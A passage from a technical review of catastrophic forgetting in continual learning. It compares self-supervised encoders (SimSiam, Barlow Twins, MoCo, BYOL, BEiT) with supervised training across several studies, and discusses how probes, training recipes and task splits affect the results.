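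SupCon and cross-entropy use the same labels, so the labels alone can't explain why cross-entropy forgot more. The two methods have different losses, and SupCon normally uses a projector.

Results on longer sequences differed slightly. Davari and colleagues split MiniImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, into 20 tasks, and ImageNet at 32 by 32 pixels into 200 tasks of five classes each. SimCLR's accuracy stayed flat across the 200 tasks. But on MiniImageNet, accuracy under cross-entropy training also stayed relatively flat, so supervised training doesn't always lead to steady decay. SupCon's accuracy on the first MiniImageNet task rose as training moved through later tasks. On the 200-task sequence, SupCon ended with higher accuracy than a replay method that stored five old images per class.

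SupCon's advantage has varied across studies and datasets. In *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, SupCon stayed close to cross-entropy. Marczak and colleagues tested it with a k-NN probe over all classes after five tasks, and it beat plain supervised training by 57.6% to 40.4% on ImageNet-100 (100 ImageNet classes) and by 49.4% to 45.3% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the difference was within the noise (60.4% to 59.8%).

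### Little forgetting and a large shortfall

In *Self-Supervised Models are Continual Learners*, Fini, Turrisi da Costa and colleagues (2021) tested more self-supervised methods than anyone before them. Their abstract appears to contradict Madaan and colleagues, since it describes the effectiveness of self-supervised models as "catastrophically reduced" when the data arrives in sequence.

They split CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 into five tasks of 20 classes each. They trained the self-supervised methods for 500 passes over each CIFAR-100 task and 400 over each ImageNet-100 task, in batches of 256. Then they fitted a linear probe that had to choose among all 100 classes. Besides Barlow Twins and SimCLR, they used four methods:

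- SwAV sorts views into learned clusters and trains each view to predict the other's cluster.
- BYOL works much like SimSiam but takes its target from a moving-average copy of the encoder.
- VICReg pulls two views together while keeping the output numbers varied and uncorrelated.
- MoCo v2+ is an update of MoCo v2 with a symmetric loss.

| Training | CIFAR-100, sequential | Forgetting | CIFAR-100, joint | ImageNet-100, sequential | Forgetting | ImageNet-100, joint |
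|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 54.1% | 6.8 | 75.6% | 63.1% | 5.6 | 81.9% |
| Barlow Twins | 54.3% | 0.4 | 70.9% | 63.1% | 10.7 | 80.4% |
| SwAV | 55.5% | 0.0 | 64.9% | 64.4% | 4.3 | 74.3% |
| BYOL | 52.7% | 0.1 | 70.5% | 66.0% | 2.9 | 80.3% |
| VICReg | 51.5% | 0.9 | 68.5% | 61.3% | 7.9 | 79.4% |
| MoCo v2+ | 47.3% | 0.2 | 69.9% | 62.0% | 8.4 | 79.3% |
| SimCLR | 48.9% | 1.0 | 65.8% | 61.5% | 8.1 | 77.5% |

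The CIFAR-100 results in the table fit the claim that self-supervised encoders forget less, since none of them forgot more than one point. On ImageNet-100, however, four of the six self-supervised methods forgot more than supervised training did, and Barlow Twins forgot nearly twice as much. Only SwAV and BYOL forgot less. Summaries rarely mention the ImageNet-100 results. Masip and colleagues, for example, cite the study among the sources for the observation that self-supervised training seems more robust.

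Self-supervised and supervised training are even closer in final accuracy. On CIFAR-100, only SwAV was clearly ahead of supervised training, by 1.4 points. Barlow Twins led by 0.2, and MoCo v2+ trailed by almost seven. Accuracy varied by more than eight points across the six self-supervised methods, so the choice among them mattered more than whether to use labels.

The two studies look contradictory because they emphasise different comparisons. Forgetting is measured against an encoder's own earlier performance, while the "catastrophic" reduction is measured against joint training. On CIFAR-100, MoCo v2+ forgot 0.2 points but still finished 22.6 points below its joint-training score.

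Probe accuracy can rise even while the encoder loses features for old classes, because the probe covers all 100 classes from the start. After one task the encoder has seen only 20 of them, and its features are poor for the whole test, including the classes it has seen. The encoder learns more about images in general from each later task, which can offset what it loses on the old classes. If the last checkpoint is the best one, forgetting is zero, but that number does not measure how good the encoder could have become.

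SimSiam also fell short of joint training in the earlier study, by 11 points on CIFAR-100 and 12 points on Tiny-ImageNet. Madaan and colleagues concluded that self-supervised training was robust because the supervised shortfalls were much larger. Fini and colleagues described the same kind of gap as damage because they wanted to close it, which they partly did with a distillation method.

In one of their side experiments, they trained on a single fifth of the ImageNet-100 classes for five times as long and compared the result with sequential training on all five tasks. SimCLR scored 63.1% with the single fifth and 61.5% with the full sequence, and Barlow Twins scored 63.5% and 63.1%. For these two methods, four more tasks of new images helped no more than extra training on the first 20 classes. BYOL improved from 60.6% with the single fifth to 66.0% with the full sequence, though its run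 on the single fifth seems to have been unstable.

Self-supervised encoders weren't reliably better prepared for new classes either. Fini and colleagues measured probe accuracy on each task just before the encoder trained on it and subtracted the accuracy of a random network. Supervised training scored 36.5 points on CIFAR-100, and the self-supervised methods ranged from 32.8 to 39.2.

If the encoders barely forgot, something else must explain the shortfall. One possible cause, identified by Hess and colleagues, is that the encoder never sees the chunks together. They argue that a network trained on one chunk learns only the simplest features that lower the loss on that chunk. Features that help only across chunks would then never develop, even if the network forgot nothing. On ImageNet-100, their ensemble, which can't forget, performed worse than incremental joint training for supervised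 training, Barlow Twins and I-JEPA alike. Every set-up had the same number of updates per chunk, so extra training on more data could not explain the result.

Hess and colleagues regard their random split as one of the hardest settings for showing the effect. Splitting by class should make the effect stronger. For example, a SimCLR encoder takes its negatives from the current task, so it never has to push images of dolphins away from images of lorries if the two classes belong to different tasks.

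In later work, Masip and colleagues report that a gap to joint training remains and tends to widen with more tasks. Fini and colleagues also saw it widen when they split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks instead of five. Barlow Twins fell from 54.3% to 49.9% and SimCLR from 48.9% to 39.3%. Using more tasks also leaves less data in each, and self-supervised methods need a lot of data.

### Carrying the features to other datasets

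As well as memory for old tasks, Madaan and colleagues tested how useful their CIFAR-100 encoders were on datasets they had not been trained on. They froze the encoders and ran the k-NN probe on handwritten digits (MNIST), small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and CIFAR-10.

| Test dataset | With labels, sequential | SimSiam, sequential | Barlow Twins, sequential | With labels, joint | SimSiam, joint |
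|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 75.0% | 86.0% | 76.1% | 92.3% | 90.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 62.4% | 76.9% | 76.8% | 86.1% | 81.1% |
| SVHN | 38.1% | 50.1% | 43.0% | 54.9% | 52.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.2% | 57.2% | 53.1% | 54.0% | 70.2% |

After sequential training, SimSiam led supervised training by 11 to 18 points. It also led when the encoders were trained on CIFAR-10, though by less on the digits and clothing. On CIFAR-100 images, SimSiam scored 34.5% and supervised training 17.4%.

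The joint-training columns help to show where this lead comes from. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, the supervised encoder was better after joint training, but it lost 17 to 24 points when the data came in sequence, while SimSiam lost two to four. SimSiam's advantage on those datasets appears only under sequential training. On CIFAR-10, its lead has little to do with forgetting, because SimSiam was already 16 points ahead after joint training and both encoders lost about the same amount under sequential training, 13 points for SimSiam and 15 for the supervised encoder.

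Madaan and colleagues wrote that unsupervised representations did better "in all cases", which overstates their results. Barlow Twins' 1.1-point lead on MNIST is smaller than the variation between runs. When Madaan and colleagues added DER to the CIFAR-100 sequence, the supervised encoder beat both self-supervised ones on SVHN and CIFAR-10. DER replays stored images and penalises changes in the network's outputs on them.

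Fini and colleagues found a more mixed result when they trained encoders on the five ImageNet-100 tasks and probed them on the photographs in DomainNet. Supervised training scored 54.3%, below Barlow Twins, SwAV and BYOL (55.0% to 56.2%) but above VICReg, MoCo v2+ and SimCLR (51.6% to 54.0%).

Marczak and colleagues found a clearer gap in 2023, again after five ImageNet-100 tasks. They ran a k-NN probe on eight datasets, including food, pets, flowers, cars and textures. Barlow Twins beat plain supervised training on all eight, with an average accuracy of 36.1% against 23.3%, and 54.0% against 29.6% on flowers. After sequential training, self-supervised features therefore seem to transfer better than those from plain supervised training, but the lead varies a great deal and was largest in the studies that used k-NN.

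### Unequal training recipes

Researchers rarely train self-supervised and supervised encoders with the same settings, because each works best with different ones. Madaan and colleagues trained the self-supervised encoders for 200 passes over each task in batches of 256, and the supervised ones for 50 passes in batches of 32. Each CIFAR-100 task in their sequence has 2,500 images, so the supervised encoders received about 3,900 weight updates per task and the self-supervised ones about 2,000, even though the supervised encoders saw each image a quarter as often.

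The difference in training length probably didn't create the gap. Madaan and colleagues report that longer training made every supervised method worse. Marczak and colleagues found that on CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, supervised encoders also did worse with many passes over the data, while self-supervised ones needed about 500 to reach good final results. Training both encoders for 200 passes would therefore have hurt the supervised one and widened the gap.

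Training all encoders the same way also doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Davari and colleagues used 50 passes for all their CIFAR-100 encoders, which suits supervised training far better than SimCLR and may partly explain SimCLR's low starting point. This disadvantage probably shrinks along the sequence, since Marczak and colleagues found that the gap between short and long self-supervised training narrowed as the number of tasks grew.

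The training recipe can change what an encoder keeps. Marczak and colleagues measured how much of the training on a first task survives training on a second. They took the first-task accuracy of an encoder trained on both tasks in sequence and subtracted the first-task accuracy of an encoder trained only on the second. A positive difference means that the sequentially trained encoder kept something specific to the first task.

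With CIFAR-10 first and CIFAR-100 second, plain supervised training scored +1.9 points and Barlow Twins scored −1.8. With SVHN second, the scores were +2.3 and −3.7. The negative scores mean that Barlow Twins would have been slightly better at CIFAR-10 if it had never trained on it. Barlow Twins scored positive with a recipe borrowed from supervised training, which cut the training passes from 500 to 100 and the learning rate from 0.3 to 0.025. However, these settings gave worse final accuracy on a long sequence, so a researcher who tunes for final accuracy will choose settings under which a self-supervised encoder retains less.

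On the same pair of datasets, the encoder trained without labels still showed less conventional forgetting. Barlow Twins lost 9.7 points on CIFAR-10 after training on CIFAR-100, while plain supervised training lost 12.4. But the supervised encoder was more accurate on CIFAR-10 both before training on CIFAR-100 (93.7% against 88.8%) and after it (81.3% against 79.1%).

Image alterations are another difference. Madaan and colleagues used the same alterations for self-supervised and supervised encoders, except for the crop. Self-supervised encoders saw random crops covering 20% to 100% of an image, enlarged to full size, while supervised encoders saw random crops that were not enlarged. The enlarged crops vary the scale of objects, which may well help with only 2,500 images per task. Fini and colleagues note that self-supervised training distorts images much more than supervised training commonly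 does. Of the three early studies, only Davari and colleagues report using the same alterations for every method, and they still found that SimCLR resisted forgetting after its first drop.

The tuning was also uneven, because Madaan and colleagues tuned the self-supervised continual learning methods themselves but took the supervised settings from an earlier study of supervised continual learning. As a partial check, they trained Barlow Twins with the settings they had chosen for SimSiam. It still forgot about 70% less than supervised training on all three datasets, so careful tuning of one method can't fully explain the difference.

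The most important difference is that the SimSiam and Barlow Twins models had a projector between the encoder and the loss, and the supervised model did not.

### How the findings fared in re-tests

Marczak and colleagues repeated the comparison on four sequences, with a k-NN probe over all classes. They started from Fini and colleagues' published code and followed that group's procedure for the self-supervised methods.

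| Sequence | Plain supervised | Barlow Twins | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | 59.8% | 76.2% | 72.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 5 tasks | 45.3% | 54.1% | 48.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 23.1% | 40.0% | 33.4% |
| ImageNet-100, 5 tasks | 40.4% | 57.0% | 54.7% |

Plain supervised training came last every time. The basic observation of 2021 therefore holds, including on ImageNet-100, where Fini and colleagues had found supervised training and Barlow Twins tied at 63.1%.

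The most likely reason for this disagreement is that the studies used different probes. On CIFAR-100 split into five tasks, they report nearly the same scores for the self-supervised encoders. Barlow Twins scored 54.1% with k-NN and 54.3% with a linear probe, and SimCLR scored 48.9% with both. Plain supervised training scored 45.3% with k-NN and 54.1% with a linear probe on CIFAR-100, and 40.4% with k-NN and 63.1% with a linear probe on ImageNet-100.

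Supervised encoders may hold more information than their k-NN scores show because, unlike a linear probe, k-NN cannot reweight features. The comparison is imperfect, since the two groups trained their supervised networks separately and perhaps differently, but it suggests that k-NN scores alone exaggerate the lead of self-supervised training. Madaan and colleagues used only k-NN to measure the lead they reported.

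The ranking of self-supervised methods also depends on the probe. On ImageNet-100, Fini and colleagues found that BYOL ranked first with a linear probe, at 66.0%, but third with k-NN, at 57.1%, behind SwAV and Barlow Twins. Masip and colleagues list differences in probes and task construction among the main reasons results in this field are hard to compare. They add that a finding about one family of self-supervised methods may not hold for another. For example, BYOL was unstable under plain sequential training when other methods were not.

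The idea that labels themselves make features more forgettable has not held up. When Marczak and colleagues gave the supervised encoder a projector of its own, it overtook both self-supervised methods on every sequence in the table except CIFAR-10.

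## How the kind of task sequence changes the gap

In the comparisons so far, almost every new task brought classes that the encoder had never seen. A new task's data may instead look just like the last task's, or show the same kinds of object in a new visual style. Sequences also vary in length, in images per task and in how often the encoder sees each image. All of these differences affect how much an encoder forgets, and some affect whether training with or without labels works better.

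### Four sequences and twelve test datasets

In 2021 Hu and colleagues trained more than 500 encoders to test how much the shift between chunks matters. They split ImageNet at random, by random classes and by distant classes, and also used a sequence of five DomainNet domains (photographs, paintings, sketches, clip art and quick line drawings) with about 48,000 images each.

For the distant classes, Hu and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a tree. They counted two ImageNet classes as similar if they shared a parent below the tree's ninth level. They put similar classes in the same group, including classes connected only through a chain of similar ones, and merged the groups into four chunks of about 250 classes and 320,000 images each. All the dog and cat breeds, for example, went into one chunk.

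The encoder was a ResNet-50, a 50-layer network. MoCo v2 training made 200 passes over each chunk. Before each new chunk, Hu and colleagues emptied MoCo's queue of 65,536 negatives, so that only the weights carried over, and gave the supervised network a new classification layer. For the sequences split by class or domain, they rotated the order of the chunks and averaged the results, so that the outcome didn't depend on a single order.

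They then tested how useful the features were on 12 other image datasets, covering food, birds, pets, flowers, cars, aircraft, scenes, textures and general objects. In the main test they froze the encoder and fitted a linear classifier to each dataset's labelled images. They also ran a few-shot test on 11 of the datasets, in which the classifier had only five classes with five labelled images each and assigned every test image to the class with the nearest mean. They ran only the few-shot test on the DomainNet encoders, because that sequence has about a fifth as much data as ImageNet. Both tests measure whether the encoder ends up as good as one trained on all the data at once, and don't directly measure whether it remembers its first chunk.

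### The shortfall from joint training

The table shows how many points of linear-classifier accuracy sequential training lost compared with joint training on the same chunks, averaged over the 12 datasets.

| Sequence | Training | After 2 chunks | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | with labels | 2.26 | 3.27 | 4.83 |
| Random split | MoCo v2 | 0.41 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| Random classes | with labels | 5.63 | 8.73 | 10.68 |
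| Random classes | MoCo v2 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 1.13 |
| Distant classes | with labels | 7.77 | 12.50 | 15.75 |
| Distant classes | MoCo v2 | 2.34 | 3.81 | 4.62 |

The shortfall grew for both kinds of encoder as the chunks became less alike. With supervised training, it more than doubled from the random split to random classes, where the classes differed between chunks. With MoCo v2, it barely changed between those two splits and grew noticeably only when the classes were also far apart in meaning. After four chunks, the difference between the two shortfalls was 3.8 points on the random split, 9.6 with random classes and 11.1 with distant classes.

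MoCo v2 generally kept improving on the test datasets as more chunks arrived, but the supervised encoder did not. On DomainNet, where the shift is also severe, Hu and colleagues found a visible shortfall for MoCo v2 and a larger one for supervised training. Results on object detection were similar.

They ran BYOL on the distant classes to check that the result was not specific to MoCo v2. Sequentially trained BYOL also fell visibly short of jointly trained BYOL, but the gap was much smaller than for supervised training. BYOL and MoCo v2 both use a moving-average copy of the encoder, so this check covers only part of the range of self-supervised methods.

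An encoder with a smaller shortfall can still be the worse one. On the linear test, the two jointly trained encoders were about equally good, so the method that lost less scored higher after sequential training. On the few-shot test, the jointly trained supervised encoder was clearly better, so the supervised method could lose more and still score higher. Features trained on labels are easier to use when few labelled examples are available. Fini and colleagues found a similar advantage after sequential training on ImageNet-100. When they fitted the linear probe to only 1% of the labels, supervised features reached 48.1% and the six self-supervised methods 39.7% to 42.6%.

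Joint training is not always an upper bound on accuracy either. In one ordering of the distant classes, the cats and dogs were in the second chunk, and the jointly trained MoCo v2 encoder got significantly worse at classifying pet breeds as two later chunks without pets were added to its training data. Hu and colleagues call this *negative transfer*, meaning that extra data does not help on a test it has little to do with. They found that it affected supervised encoders more than self-supervised ones. Some apparent forgetting on a single test dataset therefore comes from a change in the content of the training data.

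### Forgetting on the chunks themselves

To measure forgetting more directly, Hu and colleagues ran a k-NN probe with 200 neighbours on the images of each training chunk and computed backward transfer. They also computed forward transfer, which compares accuracy on a new chunk with that of an encoder trained from scratch on that chunk.

| Sequence | Training | Backward transfer (top-1) | Backward transfer (top-5) | Forward transfer (top-1) |
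|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | with labels | −9.45 | −5.46 | +8.64 |
| Random split | MoCo v2 | +3.61 | +3.60 | +7.55 |
| Random classes | with labels | −20.63 | −7.03 | −0.34 |
| Random classes | MoCo v2 | −5.17 | −1.36 | +11.05 |
| Distant classes | with labels | −40.43 | −28.66 | +4.90 |
| Distant classes | MoCo v2 | −13.24 | −11.06 | +11.01 |

Like the shortfalls, forgetting grew with the shift for both kinds of training, and it grew faster with labels. Top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the true class is among the five best guesses, usually fell less than top-1 accuracy. So the encoder often still placed old images near the right class after it had stopped ranking that class first.

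These scores use a different formula from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's. Hu and colleagues average over every step after the first, and at each step over all the chunks learned so far, including the newest. The newest chunk's change is always zero, so the score understates the damage to older chunks. If every old chunk lost the same amount, the score for a four-chunk sequence would be only about 64% of that loss, and a score of −40 would mean a loss of about 63 points. This affects both encoders alike, so the comparison between them still holds.

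The supervised score of −9.45 on the random split is odd because all four chunks contain the same 1,000 classes in the same proportions, so there are no old classes to forget. A probable reason is that the probe used the same images the encoder had trained on. A supervised network can fit the labels of individual images and later lose that fit without becoming worse at recognizing the classes in general. The new classification layer may also have contributed. It starts out random at each chunk, even when the classes stay the same, and its first updates can disturb the encoder.

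Later evidence suggests that some of the loss on random splits is real, and that it also occurs in self-supervised encoders. Hess and colleagues scored their random-split encoders on test images, and the ensemble that can't forget beat plain sequential training with cross-entropy, Barlow Twins and I-JEPA. So an encoder trained without labels can lose useful features even when the data distribution stays the same. MoCo v2's positive backward transfer is a net figure, meaning that the encoder gained more on the old images from training on later chunks than it lost.

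Hu and colleagues used CKA to compare the features of 50,000 images from the first chunk before and after later training. MoCo v2's features stayed closer to the originals than supervised features did on all three ImageNet sequences, and for both methods the similarity fell as the shift grew. They also compared each sequential encoder with its jointly trained counterpart. After two chunks of distant classes, the CKA was about 0.7 for MoCo v2 and 0.4 for supervised training. These scores are less informative than the probe results because CKA can't separate harmless changes from harmful ones, but they make it unlikely that MoCo v2's low forgetting was due to chance on one particular test.

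They also tried to reconstruct images from the features alone. For four images from the first of the distant chunks, the reconstructions from MoCo v2 kept the main content after every chunk, while those from the supervised encoder lost more detail each time. Four images are very few. The test also favours self-supervised training, because a classifier has no reason to keep details that don't separate its classes, and a blurry reconstruction may still contain everything needed to name the object. (They also measured flatter minima in the loss landscape for MoCo v2, which they propose as the reason for its robustness.)

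### Where training with labels stays ahead

Fini and colleagues also tested a random split of ImageNet-100 into five chunks and a sequence of six DomainNet domains, ordered by size from photographs to clip art. These results are much less favourable to self-supervised training. The researchers scored the encoders with a linear probe on the classes the encoders had trained on, fitting a separate probe for each DomainNet domain.

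| Training | ImageNet-100, random split | Short of joint training by | DomainNet | Short of joint training by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 75.9% | 6.0 | 55.9% | 10.5 |
| BYOL | 74.0% | 6.3 | 50.6% | 6.0 |
| Barlow Twins | 71.3% | 9.1 | 50.3% | 6.9 |
| SwAV | 70.8% | 3.5 | 49.6% | 5.0 |
| VICReg | 70.2% | 9.2 | 49.3% | 7.4 |
| MoCo v2+ | 69.5% | 8.7 | 43.2% | 10.5 |
| SimCLR | 68.9% | 8.6 | 45.1% | 7.5 |

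On the random split, supervised training ranked first, and only SwAV had a smaller shortfall relative to joint training. Hu and colleagues found nearly the opposite on their random split, where the supervised shortfall was more than four times MoCo v2's.

The two studies agree that supervised training gains more than self-supervised training when the shift between chunks is removed. In the class-by-class version of the ImageNet-100 experiment, supervised training scored 63.1%, level with Barlow Twins. Replacing the class split with a random one raised supervised accuracy by 12.8 points and self-supervised accuracy by 6.4 to 8.9. Supervised training gains more because it depends more on what each chunk contains. The studies disagree about whether the self-supervised encoders keep any advantage once the shift is gone.

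Two differences in design probably account for most of the difference between the two studies' results. Fini and colleagues tested on the classes whose labels the supervised encoder had trained on, which favors that encoder, while Hu and colleagues tested on other datasets. Fini and colleagues also used chunks of about 26,000 images, while Hu and colleagues used chunks of about 320,000. Self-supervised methods need a lot of data, so an encoder trained on a small chunk gains much more from seeing the full dataset. This would explain why MoCo v2+ fell 8.7 points short on ImageNet-100 and MoCo v2 only one point short on ImageNet.

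On DomainNet, supervised training lost more relative to joint training than most of the self-supervised methods did, but it started from such a high score that it still outperformed all of them on each of the six domains. The classes stay the same across domains, so the labels require the same distinctions throughout, and supervised training puts less pressure on the encoder to discard features for old tasks than it does when the classes change.

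Part of the larger supervised shortfall on DomainNet has a cause other than forgetting. On photographs, the first domain, supervised training ended 11.7 points below joint training and Barlow Twins a similar 10.8 points below. On clip art, the last domain, which no encoder had time to forget, supervised training was 3.7 points below joint training and Barlow Twins was 0.2 points above it.

The kind of split also determines whether training on new chunks helps. When ImageNet-100 was split by class, SimCLR and Barlow Twins did no better after training on all the chunks than after training longer on one fifth of the classes. With a random split, training on all the chunks was better than longer training on one chunk, by 1.7 points for SimCLR (68.9% against 67.2%), 1.1 for Barlow Twins and 7.3 for BYOL.

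### More tasks

The shortfalls that Hu and colleagues measured on the distant classes grew with every extra chunk. Between the second and fourth chunks, the shortfall roughly doubled for both encoders, from 7.8 to 15.8 points for the supervised encoder and from 2.3 to 4.6 for MoCo v2. The ratio of the two shortfalls barely changed, but the gap between them grew from 5.4 to 11.1 points.

An experiment with a longer sequence added 1,000 classes from the full ImageNet collection to the usual 1,000, making 2.29 million images, and split them at random into eight chunks. The shortfall again grew with each chunk for both encoders and stayed much smaller for MoCo v2.

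In the CIFAR-100 experiments of Marczak and colleagues, Barlow Twins' lead over plain supervised training grew from 8.8 points with five tasks to 16.9 with 20, and SimCLR's lead grew from 3.6 points to 10.3. However, dividing a fixed dataset into more tasks simultaneously increases the number of training rounds and reduces both the images and the classes in each round. The reduction in classes matters a great deal to supervised training with cross-entropy.

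*Learning Representations for New Sound Classes With Continual Self-Supervised Learning* (2022) compares SimCLR with supervised training on two ten-class audio datasets, one of city noises and one of acoustic scenes. SimCLR finished ahead with five tasks of two classes, and its lead was much larger with ten tasks of one class, the finest possible split. In the ten-task runs, the lead also grew as training went on.

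With one class per task, a supervised network can lower its loss without learning useful features. If its head scores only the current class, that class gets a probability of 100% whatever the features are, and the loss is zero. If the head scores all ten classes, the network can lower the loss by always predicting the current class. SimCLR still has to distinguish each recording from every other recording in the batch, so it keeps learning features even when all the recordings belong to the same class. Results from such a sequence are therefore weak evidence about how forgetful supervised features are in general, because the supervised training never produces good features.

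The total amount of forgetting depends on more than the length of the sequence. *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning* (2025) uses linear probes on the hidden layers of a ResNet to track representation forgetting of the first task along sequences from CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The total amount rises linearly with the size of the representation space, so two encoders can forget different amounts over the same ten tasks.

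### Fewer images per task

Two claims in the literature about small tasks seem to conflict. Madaan and colleagues reported in 2021 that supervised training suffers more than self-supervised training when each task has few images. Masip and colleagues write in their 2026 survey that small tasks cause significant instability in self-supervised training.

Madaan and colleagues kept their CIFAR-100 sequence at 20 tasks of five classes and cut the number of training images per task from 2,500 to 500, 200 and 100. From the largest size to the smallest, average accuracy fell by 32.2 points for supervised training and 15.8 for self-supervised training. They suggest that an encoder trained to tell all images apart learns more from each image than its class. Of the studies discussed here, this is the cleanest test of data per task, because only the number of images changed.

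The survey's claim comes from the ten-task CIFAR-100 run by Fini and colleagues, in which SimCLR and Barlow Twins both did worse than with five tasks. That run included no supervised encoder, so it can't show whether self-supervised or supervised training works better on longer task sequences.

The two claims are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. Fini and colleagues found that self-supervised training does worse on small tasks than on larger ones. Madaan and colleagues found that, on equally small tasks, supervised training got worse faster than self-supervised training. The CIFAR-100 results of Marczak and colleagues show both effects. When the tasks shrank from 10,000 images to 2,500 and their number rose from five to 20, plain supervised training lost about half of its accuracy, SimCLR about a third and Barlow Twins about a quarter, and the lead of the self-supervised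 encoders grew.

The slower decline of the self-supervised encoders is unreliable evidence about forgetting on very small tasks. If Madaan and colleagues kept their usual batch size of 256 for these encoders, a task of 100 images would not fill one batch, and 200 passes would give at most 200 weight updates. An encoder updated so few times has had little opportunity to learn or forget. The probe also had only five classes to choose from, which made classification easy. The slower decline may partly reflect what any network can do with five classes of small photographs after light training.

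The supervised encoders that Marczak and colleagues trained with a projector outperformed the self-supervised ones even with 20 tasks, so a shortage of images does not by itself make labels harmful.

### One pass, with no task boundaries

In all of the experiments above, the encoder trained on each chunk many times, and the training procedure had access to the chunk boundaries. Masip and colleagues call this the *offline* protocol. In the *online* protocol, small batches arrive in a continuous stream, usually once each, with no task boundaries marked. A robot learning from its own camera would face roughly these conditions.

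Under the rules in *CLA* (2025), the encoder may take several training steps in a row on the current batch, but it can't return to an earlier one. The paper describes this single pass as difficult because training may not converge and old batches can't be recovered.

Limiting training to a single pass over the data affects self-supervised methods more, because they need far more passes than supervised ones. The strongest evidence that they resist forgetting, from Madaan and colleagues, comes after 200 passes per task and does not establish that the advantage exists after one. An encoder that has barely begun to converge may forget very little because it has learned very little.

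Small batches cause a second problem for contrastive methods. With ten images per batch, SimCLR has only 18 negatives for each view. If the stream also presents one class at a time, most of those negatives are from the same class as the view. Masip and colleagues report that, in such streams, contrastive objectives are much more sensitive to batch size than non-contrastive ones. A result for SimCLR may therefore not apply to SimSiam or Barlow Twins, even on the same stream.

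The missing boundaries matter less for plain self-supervised training, which does the same thing at every step. Supervised training requires knowing which classes the head should cover, though the labels show when a new class appears. Boundaries matter most in the details of experiments. Hu and colleagues, for instance, emptied MoCo's queue at every new chunk. On a stream without boundaries, the queue would still hold vectors from older images when new classes arrived, so the encoder would briefly have to separate old classes from new ones.

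Recent work on online streams mostly tries to get more learning out of each image. *Replay-free Online Continual Learning with Self-Supervised MultiPatches* (2025) cuts many patches from every image instead of the usual two views, so that the encoder learns faster without storing old data. Other methods keep a buffer of past images so that the encoder can see them more than once. Masip and colleagues observe that the method in *CLA*, which ties the current encoder to a slowly moving average of itself, mainly helps early in training. If a method built to prevent forgetting helps mostly by speeding up early learning, then performance on these streams is probably limited more by learning too little than by forgetting.

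*CLIMB* (2026) uses the online setting but varies the number of classes per task at random, whereas nearly all the benchmarks described so far use tasks of equal size. Random sizes should hurt plain supervised training whenever a task contains only one or two classes, as in the audio experiment. Results would also depend on the random draw, since a large first task gives an encoder a much better start than a small one.

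## Transformers, language models and large-scale pre-training

Nearly every encoder discussed so far was a small convolutional network that started from random weights and trained only on images. Large models today are mostly *transformers*, which split an input into pieces (words, or square patches of an image) and compute each piece's features from all the other pieces. People usually start with a model already trained on a large general dataset and keep training it as new data arrives, which is called *continual pre-training*. Sequential training can then damage what the model learned before the first task as well as what it learned from the tasks.

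### Changing the input, the architecture and the objective

The widest test of whether the self-supervised advantage carries over comes from Cossu, Carta and colleagues (2024), in *Continual pre-training mitigates forgetting in language and vision*, first circulated in 2022. They varied the type of input, the architecture and the training objective, and used no method to prevent forgetting. After each stage of the stream, they copied the model and trained the copy on a separate labelled dataset, chosen to resemble the original pre-training data more than the stream. If this copy scores lower than a copy of the original model trained on the same dataset, training on the stream has caused forgetting.

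For images, the stream was iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals) in five stages, and the test was CORe50, a set of household objects. The comparison covered three encoders already trained on ImageNet. A ResNet-101 and a vision transformer (ViT) continued training with labels, while BEiT, also a transformer, continued with masked image modelling. BEiT resembles MAE, but instead of the pixels of each hidden patch, it predicts a code computed by a separate image encoder.

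The table gives accuracy on CORe50 before and after the stream, first with all weights fine-tuned on CORe50 and then with a linear probe.

| Encoder | Objective | Fine-tuned, before | Fine-tuned, after | Linear probe, before | Linear probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | labels | 94.7% | 74.4% | 82.5% | 22.0% |
| ViT, 12 layers | labels | 90.6% | 77.4% | 91.9% | 48.3% |
| BEiT, 12 layers | masked images | 90.2% | 86.5% | 52.8% | 52.5% |
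| ViT, 24 layers | labels | 93.0% | 87.7% | 82.4% | 68.3% |
| BEiT, 24 layers | masked images | 90.4% | 90.1% | 52.0% | 56.8% |

Among the smaller models, the two supervised encoders lost 20 and 13 points under fine-tuning, while BEiT lost less than four. The difference was far larger on the probe, where the ResNet lost 60 points and BEiT almost none. The supervised ViT also forgot heavily, so changing from a convolutional network to a transformer did not prevent forgetting. Cossu and colleagues concluded that the objective matters most and that the type and depth of the network matter little.

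Their own results for depth don't fit that conclusion well. The 24-layer supervised ViT lost 5 points under fine-tuning, while the 12-layer one lost 13. They treat this as an exception that needs more study, because accuracy usually peaked after one epoch of fine-tuning and then dropped quickly. Although the larger supervised encoder forgot more than the larger BEiT, its final probe accuracy was 11 points higher.

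BEiT's probe scores are hard to interpret because a masked-image encoder can hold a lot of information that a linear classifier can't reach. Masip and colleagues recommend judging such encoders by fine-tuning. Before the stream, BEiT's probe accuracy was only 52.8%, although it reaches 90.2% when fine-tuned. An encoder with little linearly readable information also has little of it to lose. Fine-tuning, however, can hide forgetting because the encoder can relearn what it lost. With only one epoch of fine-tuning, the ResNet fell from 94.3% to 57.6%, so part of its 74.4% in the table comes from relearning. BEiT fell from 82.5% to 77.1% on the same schedule.

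Two aspects of the design may also have helped BEiT. First, the encoder that supplied its target codes stayed fixed through the whole stream, so the form of the prediction problem never changed. Second, Cossu and colleagues didn't measure how well the image encoders learned iNaturalist. They did run that check on text, to rule out a model that forgets nothing because it barely changes. That remains possible for the 12-layer BEiT, but the 24-layer one gained almost five points of probe accuracy, so its features did change.

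### Language models

The text half of the study used RoBERTa and BERT, two 12-layer transformers pre-trained by *masked language modelling*, which hides words in a sentence and trains the network to fill them in. The stream consisted of scientific abstracts in five stages, each with 20,000 abstracts from two subject areas. The two tests were classifying the sentiment of tweets and QNLI, the task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question.

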